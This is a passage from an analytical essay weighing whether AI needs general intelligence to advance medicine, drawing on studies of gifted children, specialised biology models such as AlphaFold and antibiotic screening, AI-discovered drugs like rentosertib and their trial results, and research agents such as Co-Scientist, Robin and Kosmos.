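The best evidence about scientists comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. The children took the SAT, a university entrance test, by the age of 13, several years earlier than usual. The researchers could therefore distinguish between children who would all have got top marks on a test for their own age.

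Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 children in the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. The higher their early mathematics score, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This held even among people with the same level of degree, so the higher scorers were not ahead simply because more of them had doctorates.

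Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, review five decades of such research in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021). They found the same pattern in a group of more than 2,300 people. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 15% later held a patent, as did 9% of a similar group of 259 from another programme, compared with about 1% of the general population.

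These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold in science. But they don't prove that ability caused the achievements, because children who did very well at 13 may also have had more encouragement and more interest in science. A patent is also weak evidence of creativity, since many patents cover minor improvements.

The same study found that the pattern of a child's abilities predicted the field in which they later succeeded. Researchers tested 563 of the children on spatial skills, such as imagining how objects look from another angle. Of these children, 160 had published work or held a patent by age 48. Patent holders tended to have been stronger in spatial than verbal ability, and the opposite was true of people who published in the humanities or social sciences. Mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together accounted for 18% of the variation in their fields of achievement.

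Other evidence suggests that creativity is specific to particular fields. In the 1990s the psychologist John Baer asked schoolchildren to write poems and stories and to make up mathematical problems, and had experts judge the results. Children who did well at one task were only slightly more likely to do well at another. Among adults, some of this specialisation must come from time and training, because few people can spend 10,000 hours on chemistry and another 10,000 on composing.

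This research gives some reason to think an AI biologist would not need the literary gifts that Amodei includes in his definition of powerful AI. But the abilities behind scientific achievement are less specialised than the achievement itself. People who published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics tended to score highly in all three abilities, including verbal ability.

### Why results about people don't transfer to machines

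People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Wai and Brown cite average correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 between narrow abilities. Psychologists call this shared variation the general factor, or g. It describes how abilities vary together across a population, probably because people's genes, health and schooling affect many abilities at once.

Abilities that occur together in people need not occur together in machines. Fast runners also tend to be good jumpers, but a car is faster than any of them and can't jump. So even a strong correlation between scientific creativity and social skill in people would not prove that a creative machine needs social skill.

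Weak correlations are equally poor evidence that a machine wouldn't need general intelligence. Everyone in these studies could follow instructions, use common sense and remember what happened yesterday. An ability in which people hardly differ can't correlate much with anything, even if it is essential. A scientist who forgot every experiment overnight would struggle to make discoveries, but no study of healthy volunteers would show that memory from one day to the next matters. Psychologists have compared people with more and less general intelligence, but the question about AI is whether a machine could be creative without most of the abilities those people share.

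### Which abilities research draws on

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, takes its ten abilities from research on human intelligence and gives them equal weight in the total score. The table gives rough estimates of how much each ability matters at three points in medical research. These estimates are not part of the definition.

| Ability | Finding a hypothesis | Designing an experiment | Running a trial |
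|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | High | High | High |
| Reading and writing | High | High | High |
| Mathematics | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reasoning about new problems | High | High | High |
| Working memory | High | High | Medium |
| Storing new long-term memories | Medium | Medium | High |
| Recalling memories | High | Medium | High |
| Understanding images | Medium | Medium | Medium |
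| Understanding sound | Low | Low | Medium |
| Speed | Low | Low | Medium |

Finding a hypothesis draws on at least eight of the ten abilities, but each ability is broad. "General knowledge" includes history and culture as well as science, and "reasoning" includes working out what other people believe. Someone looking for the cause of Alzheimer's needs the scientific part of each, while someone running a trial also has to understand why volunteers drop out or why a hospital is behind schedule. An AI that was expert only in science would therefore have part of nearly every ability, instead of having some abilities and lacking others.

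The definition hardly measures creativity; its closest measure is a small test of how fluently a system produces ideas. It also leaves out physical skill, which people need for much laboratory work.

Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of just under 60%. Both models are now old, so these totals are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but the models are still good examples of uneven abilities. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a combination that no healthy person has.

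Such a gap would matter most in a trial, which can last for years, but it would also affect discovery. Fleming, for example, drew on his memory of lysozyme when he looked at his mouldy plate. Written notes could replace some of this memory if the system recorded the right things and looked them up at the right time.

### Whether science is itself a general ability

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, thinks the distinction between scientific and general ability is largely mistaken. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he uses the term "STEM-level AGI" for AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can.

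Bensinger argues from human evolution. People can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although neither helped our ancestors survive. Evolution shaped the brain for other problems, yet the same brain works for all the sciences. Bensinger infers that one general capacity underlies them, which he calls "general intelligence." By that definition, an AI that could do every hard science would be generally intelligent, even if it had never written a poem or run a meeting.

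Some machines excel at one science and can do nothing else, which is a reason to think scientific creativity can be separated from general intelligence. AlphaFold can't do astrophysics or even explain why a protein matters. Evolution produced scientists by producing general intelligence, but engineers can build a system for a single problem.

Bensinger can accept this, since his claim is about systems that do all the sciences. He contrasts such systems with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which has to consider only positions on a board. Reasoning about the physical world raises different kinds of problems.

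AlphaFold also has the limitation that Boden saw in BACON. Scientists had already posed the question and spent decades measuring the protein structures from which AlphaFold learned. In Boden's terms, AlphaFold explored, so its success is good evidence that a machine can explore one part of science without general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could choose the question or bring in an idea from another field.

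Medical research often needs ideas from other fields. Penicillin drew on bacteriology, chemistry and the brewing industry's knowledge of fermentation, and GLP-1 drugs drew on gene cloning, hormone research and the study of lizard venom. A system with knowledge this broad might not be limited to science. If it could teach itself immunology, then materials science, then a field that did not exist when its makers trained it, it could probably learn how hospitals work too. It would then have most of what we mean by general intelligence, including the ability to learn new tasks, and any lack of social skill might only reflect what it had studied so far.

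Bensinger's argument shows that broad scientific ability is a large part of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that social ability must come with it. Scientists can often check an idea against a calculation or an experiment, whereas feedback on how to win a patient's trust is slower and more ambiguous. A system could therefore be very good at learning from clear results and still learn poorly from people.

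A much narrower system could still have done a great deal for medicine. Given the rules of peptide chemistry and the goal of a longer-lasting hormone, it might have designed semaglutide. But it is less clear what would have led it to look for a hormone in Gila monster venom.

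## What specialised biological models have achieved

Biologists already use many AI systems that each solve one kind of problem very well but can't solve others. Some predict a molecule's shape, some predict what a known molecule will do, and some generate new molecules.

### From a protein's sequence to its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can stick to. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shape like this:

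1. A scientist enters the protein's sequence of amino acids.
2. The program finds related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.
3. A neural network uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, and then where the atoms are. It feeds its answer back in a few times to improve it.
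4. The scientist gets a three-dimensional model, with a score for how far to trust each part.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had solved. It then entered the model in CASP, a competition to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and a prediction that scores above about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result.

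In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of the structure of nearly every human protein. A writer for Transformer recalls that a friend who had spent years photographing one protein under an electron microscope wondered whether his work was now finished. The predictions were high-confidence for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, though laboratory structures covered 17%. Many of the remaining stretches have no fixed shape to predict.

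Newer models predict more of what drug designers need to know. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Its makers say it is nearly as accurate as detailed physics simulations and about 1,000 times faster. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, said its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on difficult protein-drug pairs. Isomorphic ran that comparison itself and has kept most of the system's method secret.

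### Which medical problems resemble protein folding

Transformer gives three reasons for AlphaFold's success. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held decades of clean, standardised structures. DeepMind knew exactly what the output should be. And scientists already had ways to check whether a prediction was right.

It also helped that a protein's sequence contains most of the information needed to work out its shape. A drug's effect on a patient depends on the patient's genes, other illnesses and other medicines as well as the drug's chemical formula, so even a very good model couldn't predict it reliably from the formula alone.

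Few medical problems meet all these conditions:

| Problem | Existing data | Precise answer? | Quick test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein | Large, clean archive | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a molecule stops a bacterium growing | Modest, but cheap to add to | Yes | Yes, overnight in a dish |
| Whether a drug will harm the liver | Patchy | Partly | Partly, since cells and animals miss some harms |
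| What causes Alzheimer's | Scattered, much of it from brains after death | No | No |

Cancer is also a poor fit for the conditions on this list. Transformer points out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank", and that the right answer could be anything from a pill to a living cell therapy. Researchers usually have to destroy a cell to measure what is in it, so they can't watch the same tumour cell change over time.

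Some companies are trying to create the missing data. Jory Bell, who invests in biology companies, told Transformer that he now favours those with a new way to build a data set where none exists. This could make more problems suitable for specialised models. The approach works best when experiments are fast and small enough to run by the thousand. It works much less well for questions like whether a drug lengthens a monkey's life.

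### Screening for antibiotics

Antibiotics are one of the best areas of medicine for this approach because researchers can test thousands of molecules on bacteria in a dish, and the results predict patient outcomes unusually well.

In 2020 a team led by James Collins at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, 120 of which stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network starts with a short numerical description of each atom in a molecule and repeatedly updates it using the descriptions of the atoms bonded to it. It then combines the atom descriptions into one description of the whole molecule and estimates the chance that the molecule will stop *E. coli* from growing.

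The team used the network to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the highest-ranked, and 51 worked. Only two of the 63 lowest-ranked did. A molecule near the top of the list was about ten times as likely to work as one in the original training set.

The researchers picked an abandoned diabetes drug from the 51 because its structure was unlike that of known antibiotics and it seemed likely to be safe. They named it halicin, and it cleared drug-resistant infections in mice. More than five years later, halicin is still not a medicine, partly because companies earn little from new antibiotics, which doctors keep in reserve.

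Screening doesn't always produce so many hits. In 2023 researchers at MIT and McMaster University tested 240 molecules that a similar model had picked against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a dangerous hospital bacterium. Only nine worked, but one of them, abaucin, was potent and selective.

In 2025 Collins's group went from searching lists of existing molecules to designing new ones. Its models generated more than 36 million possible compounds aimed at gonorrhoea and the resistant bacterium MRSA. Chemists made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Two of these also worked in mice. Many of the designs were impractical to make, which seriously limited the project.

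### Generating proteins and genomes

Researchers usually generate new proteins with diffusion, a method image generators also use. They take known protein structures, scramble them a little at a time, and train a network to undo the scrambling. The trained network can then turn a random cloud of atoms into a plausible protein structure. If scientists give it the surface of a target, it can shape the new protein to fit. Another network chooses an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape, and a model like AlphaFold predicts whether it would.

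Scientists measure these systems by their hit rate, the share of tested designs that work. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, reached about 19% in 2023, whereas older methods often needed thousands of attempts per target. BindCraft, a 2025 method from a team in Switzerland and the United States, adjusts a protein's sequence until the structure AlphaFold predicts for it fits the target.

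Antibodies are harder to design because the loops that bind to a target vary so much. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery announced Chai-2, a large improvement on earlier methods, which had hit rates below 0.1%. MIT researchers released BoltzGen the same year and had outside laboratories test it on targets unlike those in its training data.

Evo, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, generates DNA. Its makers trained it on genomes to predict the next letter, as a chatbot is trained to predict the next word. In 2025 they trained it further on a family of small viruses that infect bacteria, then used it to write complete viral genomes. Some of these genomes produced working viruses, and some of those, used together, overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

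| System | Designs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BindCraft | Small proteins | Binding the target | 46% of designs on average, across 12 targets |
| Chai-2 | Antibodies | Binding the target | 16% of designs, with at least one success for half of 52 targets |
| BoltzGen | Small proteins and antibody fragments | Strong binding | At least one success for 6 of 9 unfamiliar targets |
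| Collins's antibiotic models | Small molecules | Killing bacteria selectively | 7 of the 24 made |
| Evo | Viral genomes | A virus that infects bacteria | 16 of the 285 assembled |

These numbers are impressive, but they are a poor basis for ranking the systems because the targets differed in difficulty, and in most cases the developers chose the targets and reported the results themselves. A protein that binds its target may still break down in the blood, provoke the immune system, or work as designed without affecting the disease.

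### How software found rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is the best test so far of what AI can do between choosing a drug target and treating a patient. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, used software both to pick the target and to design the molecule. IPF gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it.

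*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Insilico's scientists gave the software measurements of gene activity and other molecules in patients' tissue, along with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grants and trial records. They told it to consider only kinases, a large family of proteins that are fairly easy to block with drugs, and to favour new targets. The software ranked TNIK highest.

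Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but say that nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. The leader of the drug's trials exaggerates this in a company statement (Insilico Medicine, 2026), saying that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. The software seems to have combined scattered evidence, much as Don Swanson did with fish oil, but with far more data.

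To design the drug, the scientists chose the pocket in TNIK where the molecule should sit and specified how it should attach. They started from published structures of the protein that other researchers had obtained with earlier TNIK blockers bound to it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* argues that this kind of design can work when the target has one dominant shape that a drug can bind, as TNIK does. The early molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly and broke down quickly in liver tests, so the team had to improve them to produce rentosertib.

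Finding a target and developing a finished candidate took about 18 months in all. In the Eli Lilly timetable, getting from a known target to a candidate takes 4.5 years of a 13.5-year path. Saving three years would make the whole path about 1.3 times as fast.

### Rentosertib in patients

The phase 2a trial compared three doses with a placebo in 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety over 12 weeks, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

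AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports these results:

| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 |

Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference of about 119 ml would be valuable if it lasted, since untreated patients typically lose around 200 ml a year.

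The evidence is still weak. If the two groups are treated as independent, combining their intervals gives a rough 95% range of −11 to 248 ml for the difference. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with none. Twelve weeks is also very short for a disease that progresses over years.

Safety is also uncertain. Serious adverse events occurred in 7 of the 18 patients on the best-performing dose, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo, although PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the hospital that led the trial, says there were no serious safety issues. With so few patients, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

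A phase 3 trial, in which Insilico dosed the first patient in September 2026, should settle much of this. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the study should run until the end of 2029. The software saved time before the trials, but it hasn't shortened the wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse.

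### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

The most widely cited count, a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the analysis's success rates as 21 of 24 in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

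The phase 1 success rate of about 88% is clearly better than the usual 40 to 65%, although AI may not account for all of the difference. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these programmes use familiar biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional drug of the same type.

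Ten phase 2 results are too few to say much, since four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. People also disagree about what to compare the 40% with. Jayatunga and colleagues considered it ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment data firm PitchBook called it an improvement on an industry average of 29%. In late 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gave a newer figure of 45%, also from limited data.

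PitchBook estimates that the chance of a candidate getting from phase 1 to approval could rise from about 8% to 18%. One can get the same result by combining the AI rates for phases 1 and 2 with the ordinary rates for phase 3 and review:

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.18

That would more than double the number of approved drugs per candidate. But it assumes that both early rates hold up and that AI drugs do no worse than others in phase 3. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few had finished late-stage trials. He has good reason to claim otherwise, so I give his view more weight than PitchBook's.

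Several well-known programmes have ended badly:

- DSP-1181, one of the first drugs that companies promoted as AI-designed, stopped after phase 1 despite a good safety record, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.
- Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed limited efficacy. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of such failures, says this contributed to cuts in the company's pipeline.
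- Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this type didn't work well enough.
- Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes.

Ordinary drugs often fail like this too, so the list doesn't show that AI does worse. At least two of these drugs seem to have failed for lack of efficacy, which better chemistry would not necessarily have fixed. The chemist Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, said at a Shanghai event that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

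### What counts as an AI-designed drug

Whether any AI-designed drug has won approval depends on how "AI-designed" is defined. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules and vaccines that AI had helped discover, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs aimed at targets that AI had found. Rentosertib would meet a much stricter definition, because software helped choose both the target and the molecule.

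By November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) had found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in the drug's two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, about 70% of people taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 12% on placebo and 31% on an older pill. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in early 2027.

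Zasocitinib looks like an excellent drug, but it is weak evidence for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations with some machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Researchers also knew the target well, and a rival drug that acts on it had been on sale since 2022. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, also has a well-known target and a rival drug already on sale. Its makers say they optimised it with AI, and it is now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. So of these three late-stage drugs, only rentosertib tests whether software can find a good new target.

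China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug that its developers call "AI-assisted". Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that scientists used a chemical method to search a library of 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model narrowed these to nine, six of which proved highly active. Mprosevir came out of this search, and took three and a half years to get from the discovery of the candidate to the end of clinical trials.

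Using the AI, the team avoided testing about 90 molecules one by one, which is useful but isn't the same as designing a drug. The report omits how many of the rejected molecules would have worked, so readers can't tell from it how much better than chance the model was.

### Language models trained on biology

Some newer models are harder to classify because their makers started with a general language model and trained it further on biology.

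OpenAI made GPT-4b micro from a small version of GPT-4o, using protein sequences, biological text and structural data. Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, wanted to improve SOX2 and KLF4, two of the Yamanaka factors, which are proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions do this slowly and in very few cells. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 30% of the model's SOX2 redesigns and nearly half of its KLF4 redesigns beat the natural versions in Retro's tests. The best combinations raised some stem cell markers more than fiftyfold.

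Many of the successful proteins differed from the natural ones by more than 100 amino acids, so the model made much more than small adjustments. But the two companies reported these results themselves, from tests in laboratory cells, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a major investor in Retro. A fiftyfold rise in a marker also doesn't mean that any treatment would work fifty times better.

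Google and Yale University built C2S-Scale on Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. They turned each cell into a "sentence" by listing its genes in order of activity, so that a language model could read it. They then looked for a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug. In laboratory tests, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, increased antigen presentation (the display of molecular fragments that immune cells can recognise) by about 50%. Google said nobody had reported this effect before.

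I would call both models specialised, because generality depends on what a system can do well, and neither could plan a trial or run a laboratory. Their origin still matters because, if the cheapest way to build a good biological model is to start from a general one, general AI may be the likelier route to cures even when a specialised model finds them.

The evidence is mixed on whether biological models benefit from training on ordinary text. Evo was trained only on DNA and could write working viral genomes, so designing biological sequences doesn't require training on English. But an earlier version of Google's cell model performed better when it was first trained on ordinary text. A language model also lets scientists describe an unusual experiment in words, which helped in the search for silmitasertib. The starting model doesn't need to be anywhere near AGI, since Gemma is small by current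 standards and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### What people still supplied

In all these projects, people chose the problem, such as finding antibiotics or redesigning Yamanaka factors, and usually the target as well. They also produced the training data and ran the tests. The models supplied candidates and predictions, often far faster than people could have.

People also did most of the interpretation of results, though models have begun to help. In 2025 researchers at McMaster and MIT were studying enterololin, a new antibiotic that kills certain gut bacteria and spares most others. A model predicted within minutes which bacterial protein the drug attacks, which greatly narrowed the possibilities the team had to consider, and they then spent months confirming the prediction with experiments. Biologists had already found the drug and chosen the question that the model was used to answer.

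Rentosertib is the main exception to the rule that people choose a drug's target, and Insilico's test of its software shows how hard that choice is to automate. Ren and colleagues trained the models on data from before a cutoff date, then checked whether they could predict which targets the drug industry would later take up. This is a sensible way to test foresight without waiting years for new trials. But about 70% of the industry's candidates fail in phase 2, so a model could do very well on this test by predicting the industry's choices, including targets whose drugs fail.

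## What general-purpose models have achieved as researchers

Choosing what a drug should act on has been harder to automate than designing the drug. Since 2025 several groups have tried to automate that choice with general-purpose models, which can read papers from any field, propose a cause or a treatment, and suggest how to test it. These systems are the closest yet to the virtual biologist in Amodei's forecast, although people still do most of the laboratory work.

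### How Google's Co-Scientist forms a hypothesis

Google announced Co-Scientist in February 2025 and published it in the journal *Nature* in May 2026. It runs many copies of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and gives each a different job. Developers call these copies agents. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary words, and the agents then go through a cycle that Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes:

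1. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and assigns them.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system doesn't explore the same idea many times over.
4. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's reviewer would.
5. A ranking agent pits hypotheses against each other in simulated debates and picks a winner each time.
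6. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the best ones, which then go back into the tournament.
7. A meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

Other research systems use a similar arrangement of proposers, critics and judges, as *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the expected chance that the first one wins is

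E = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The winner of each debate takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. With a common chess setting, the hypothesis rated 1,400 would gain 8 points by winning and lose 24 by losing.

Google DeepMind says the system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against papers and databases. The system can also use specialised models such as AlphaFold.

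In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the tournament is one more test for ranking candidates, so its value depends on how well its rankings predict results in patients, which nobody has measured. Google's researchers found that higher-rated answers were more often correct on a set of hard science questions, but those questions had known answers. The debates also add no new facts about the body. They can weed out an idea that contradicts the literature, but will probably miss an error that is repeated there.

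### Drugs for liver scarring

The most informative medical test of Co-Scientist took place in the Stanford University laboratory of Gary Peltz, who studies liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The scientists asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist named drugs that should act on the mechanism each one proposed.

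Peltz's team tried the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that two of the drugs reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which the FDA has approved for a type of cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that vorinostat reduced one response to a scarring signal, a change in how cells package their DNA, by 91%. This doesn't mean that it reduced scarring by 91%.

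Peltz had also picked two drugs himself, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that neither helped. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* reports that his choices had more published evidence behind them than the system's did, and that Google gave him a small amount of money for the tests.

Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If two of the five were effective and chance alone decided who picked which drugs, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time.

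People also disagree about whether Co-Scientist's suggestions were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. Google DeepMind says that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis. Both could be true if most of the earlier work was on other organs. Co-Scientist still found a lead that a specialist had passed over, which is useful whether or not it counts as a discovery.

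Co-Scientist also suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scientists chose which ones to test, and these inhibited leukaemia cells in dishes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like this support only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that worked in laboratory cells. Most drugs that fail in patients have passed tests of that kind.

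### An answer the scientists already had

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered in experiments they had not yet published. They had spent over ten years studying how certain mobile pieces of DNA get from one species of bacteria to another, and had recently found that these pieces pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that Co-Scientist's top hypothesis matched this finding.

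The match is less surprising because the team had also given the system its own 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only inside a single infected cell. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published "in different bits" and that the system put them together. In Boden's terms, this was combinational creativity, as was Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

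Co-Scientist could have saved the team some of the time it took to think of the hypothesis. The team would still have had to choose a question worth asking and do the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true.

### How Robin chose an eye drug

Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, goes a step further because it also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to choose the next ones. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. The project went like this:

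1. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. It ranked them and settled on one: cells at the back of the eye become worse at clearing away debris.
2. It read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drugs that might improve the clearing, and ranked those too.
3. Scientists tested the top five in laboratory cells. A compound called Y-27632 worked.
4. Robin suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 affects. The activity of one gene, which helps cells pump out fats, tripled.
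5. Robin proposed more drugs, and the scientists tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that doctors in Japan already use.

Robin calculated that ripasudil made the cells clear debris 7.5 times as well as untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same experiment got 1.75 times. Both analyses found an improvement, but a drug company deciding whether to spend money on ripasudil would care a lot about which number is right.

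People picked the disease and did all the laboratory work. Robin had proposed a material for the cells to clear, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead, which were easier to get. Robin's experimental outlines weren't detailed enough to follow at the bench, and its data analysis relied heavily on instructions from experts.

Robin used a language model to rank its hypotheses. The researchers based the model's instructions on the preferences of human experts, and on average about seven of its top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair of hypotheses again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This makes expert-like judgement cheap and consistent, but if the experts are wrong about what will work, Robin will be too.

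Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved debris clearing in cells from human donors. Researchers had also proposed drugs of this type for other eye diseases. Robin's contribution was to suggest using them to improve debris clearing in dry macular degeneration. Its makers said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a leap like AlphaGo's famous move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

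*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of the work published in *Nature* in May 2026 included tests in cells taken directly from human retinas. Nature Asia notes that ripasudil still needs animal tests and clinical trials for this use.

Robin ran on two general-purpose models that are now old, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its developers first let it plan its own work, but it nearly always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the planning with a fixed program. Finding ripasudil therefore required wide reading and some scientific reasoning, but very little autonomy and no social skill.

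### Longer runs and robot laboratories

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, developed Robin's successor, Kosmos. Unlike Robin, Kosmos involves no experiments, but its analysis runs for much longer. A scientist supplies a data set and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data and reading papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with the team estimated that a long run did about six months of their own work.

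Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% accurate. They judged about 86% of statements about data analysis and 82% of those about the literature accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the findings, the most creative part of the work. If a conclusion rested on three interpretations, each with an independent 58% chance of being right, all three would be right only about 20% of the time. Someone who knows the field still has to check which claims are sound, which uses up some of the six months saved.

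In February 2026, OpenAI reported a project with the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks that used GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a protein in a liquid extract of cells. The model proposed recipes, robots in Ginkgo's largely automated laboratory mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost had fallen by 40%.

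This is close to the loop Amodei imagines, but the problem was easy to automate. People had chosen a single number for GPT-5 to improve, and the robots could measure it quickly. Most of the work was exploration in Boden's sense, since the model was searching through recipes for a known process. The project used one well-studied protein, so the same recipes might not work as well for others.

### Advice at the bench

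Few laboratories have robots like Ginkgo's. In the rest, an AI has to rely on people to do the physical work, and good advice does not necessarily make them skilful at it.

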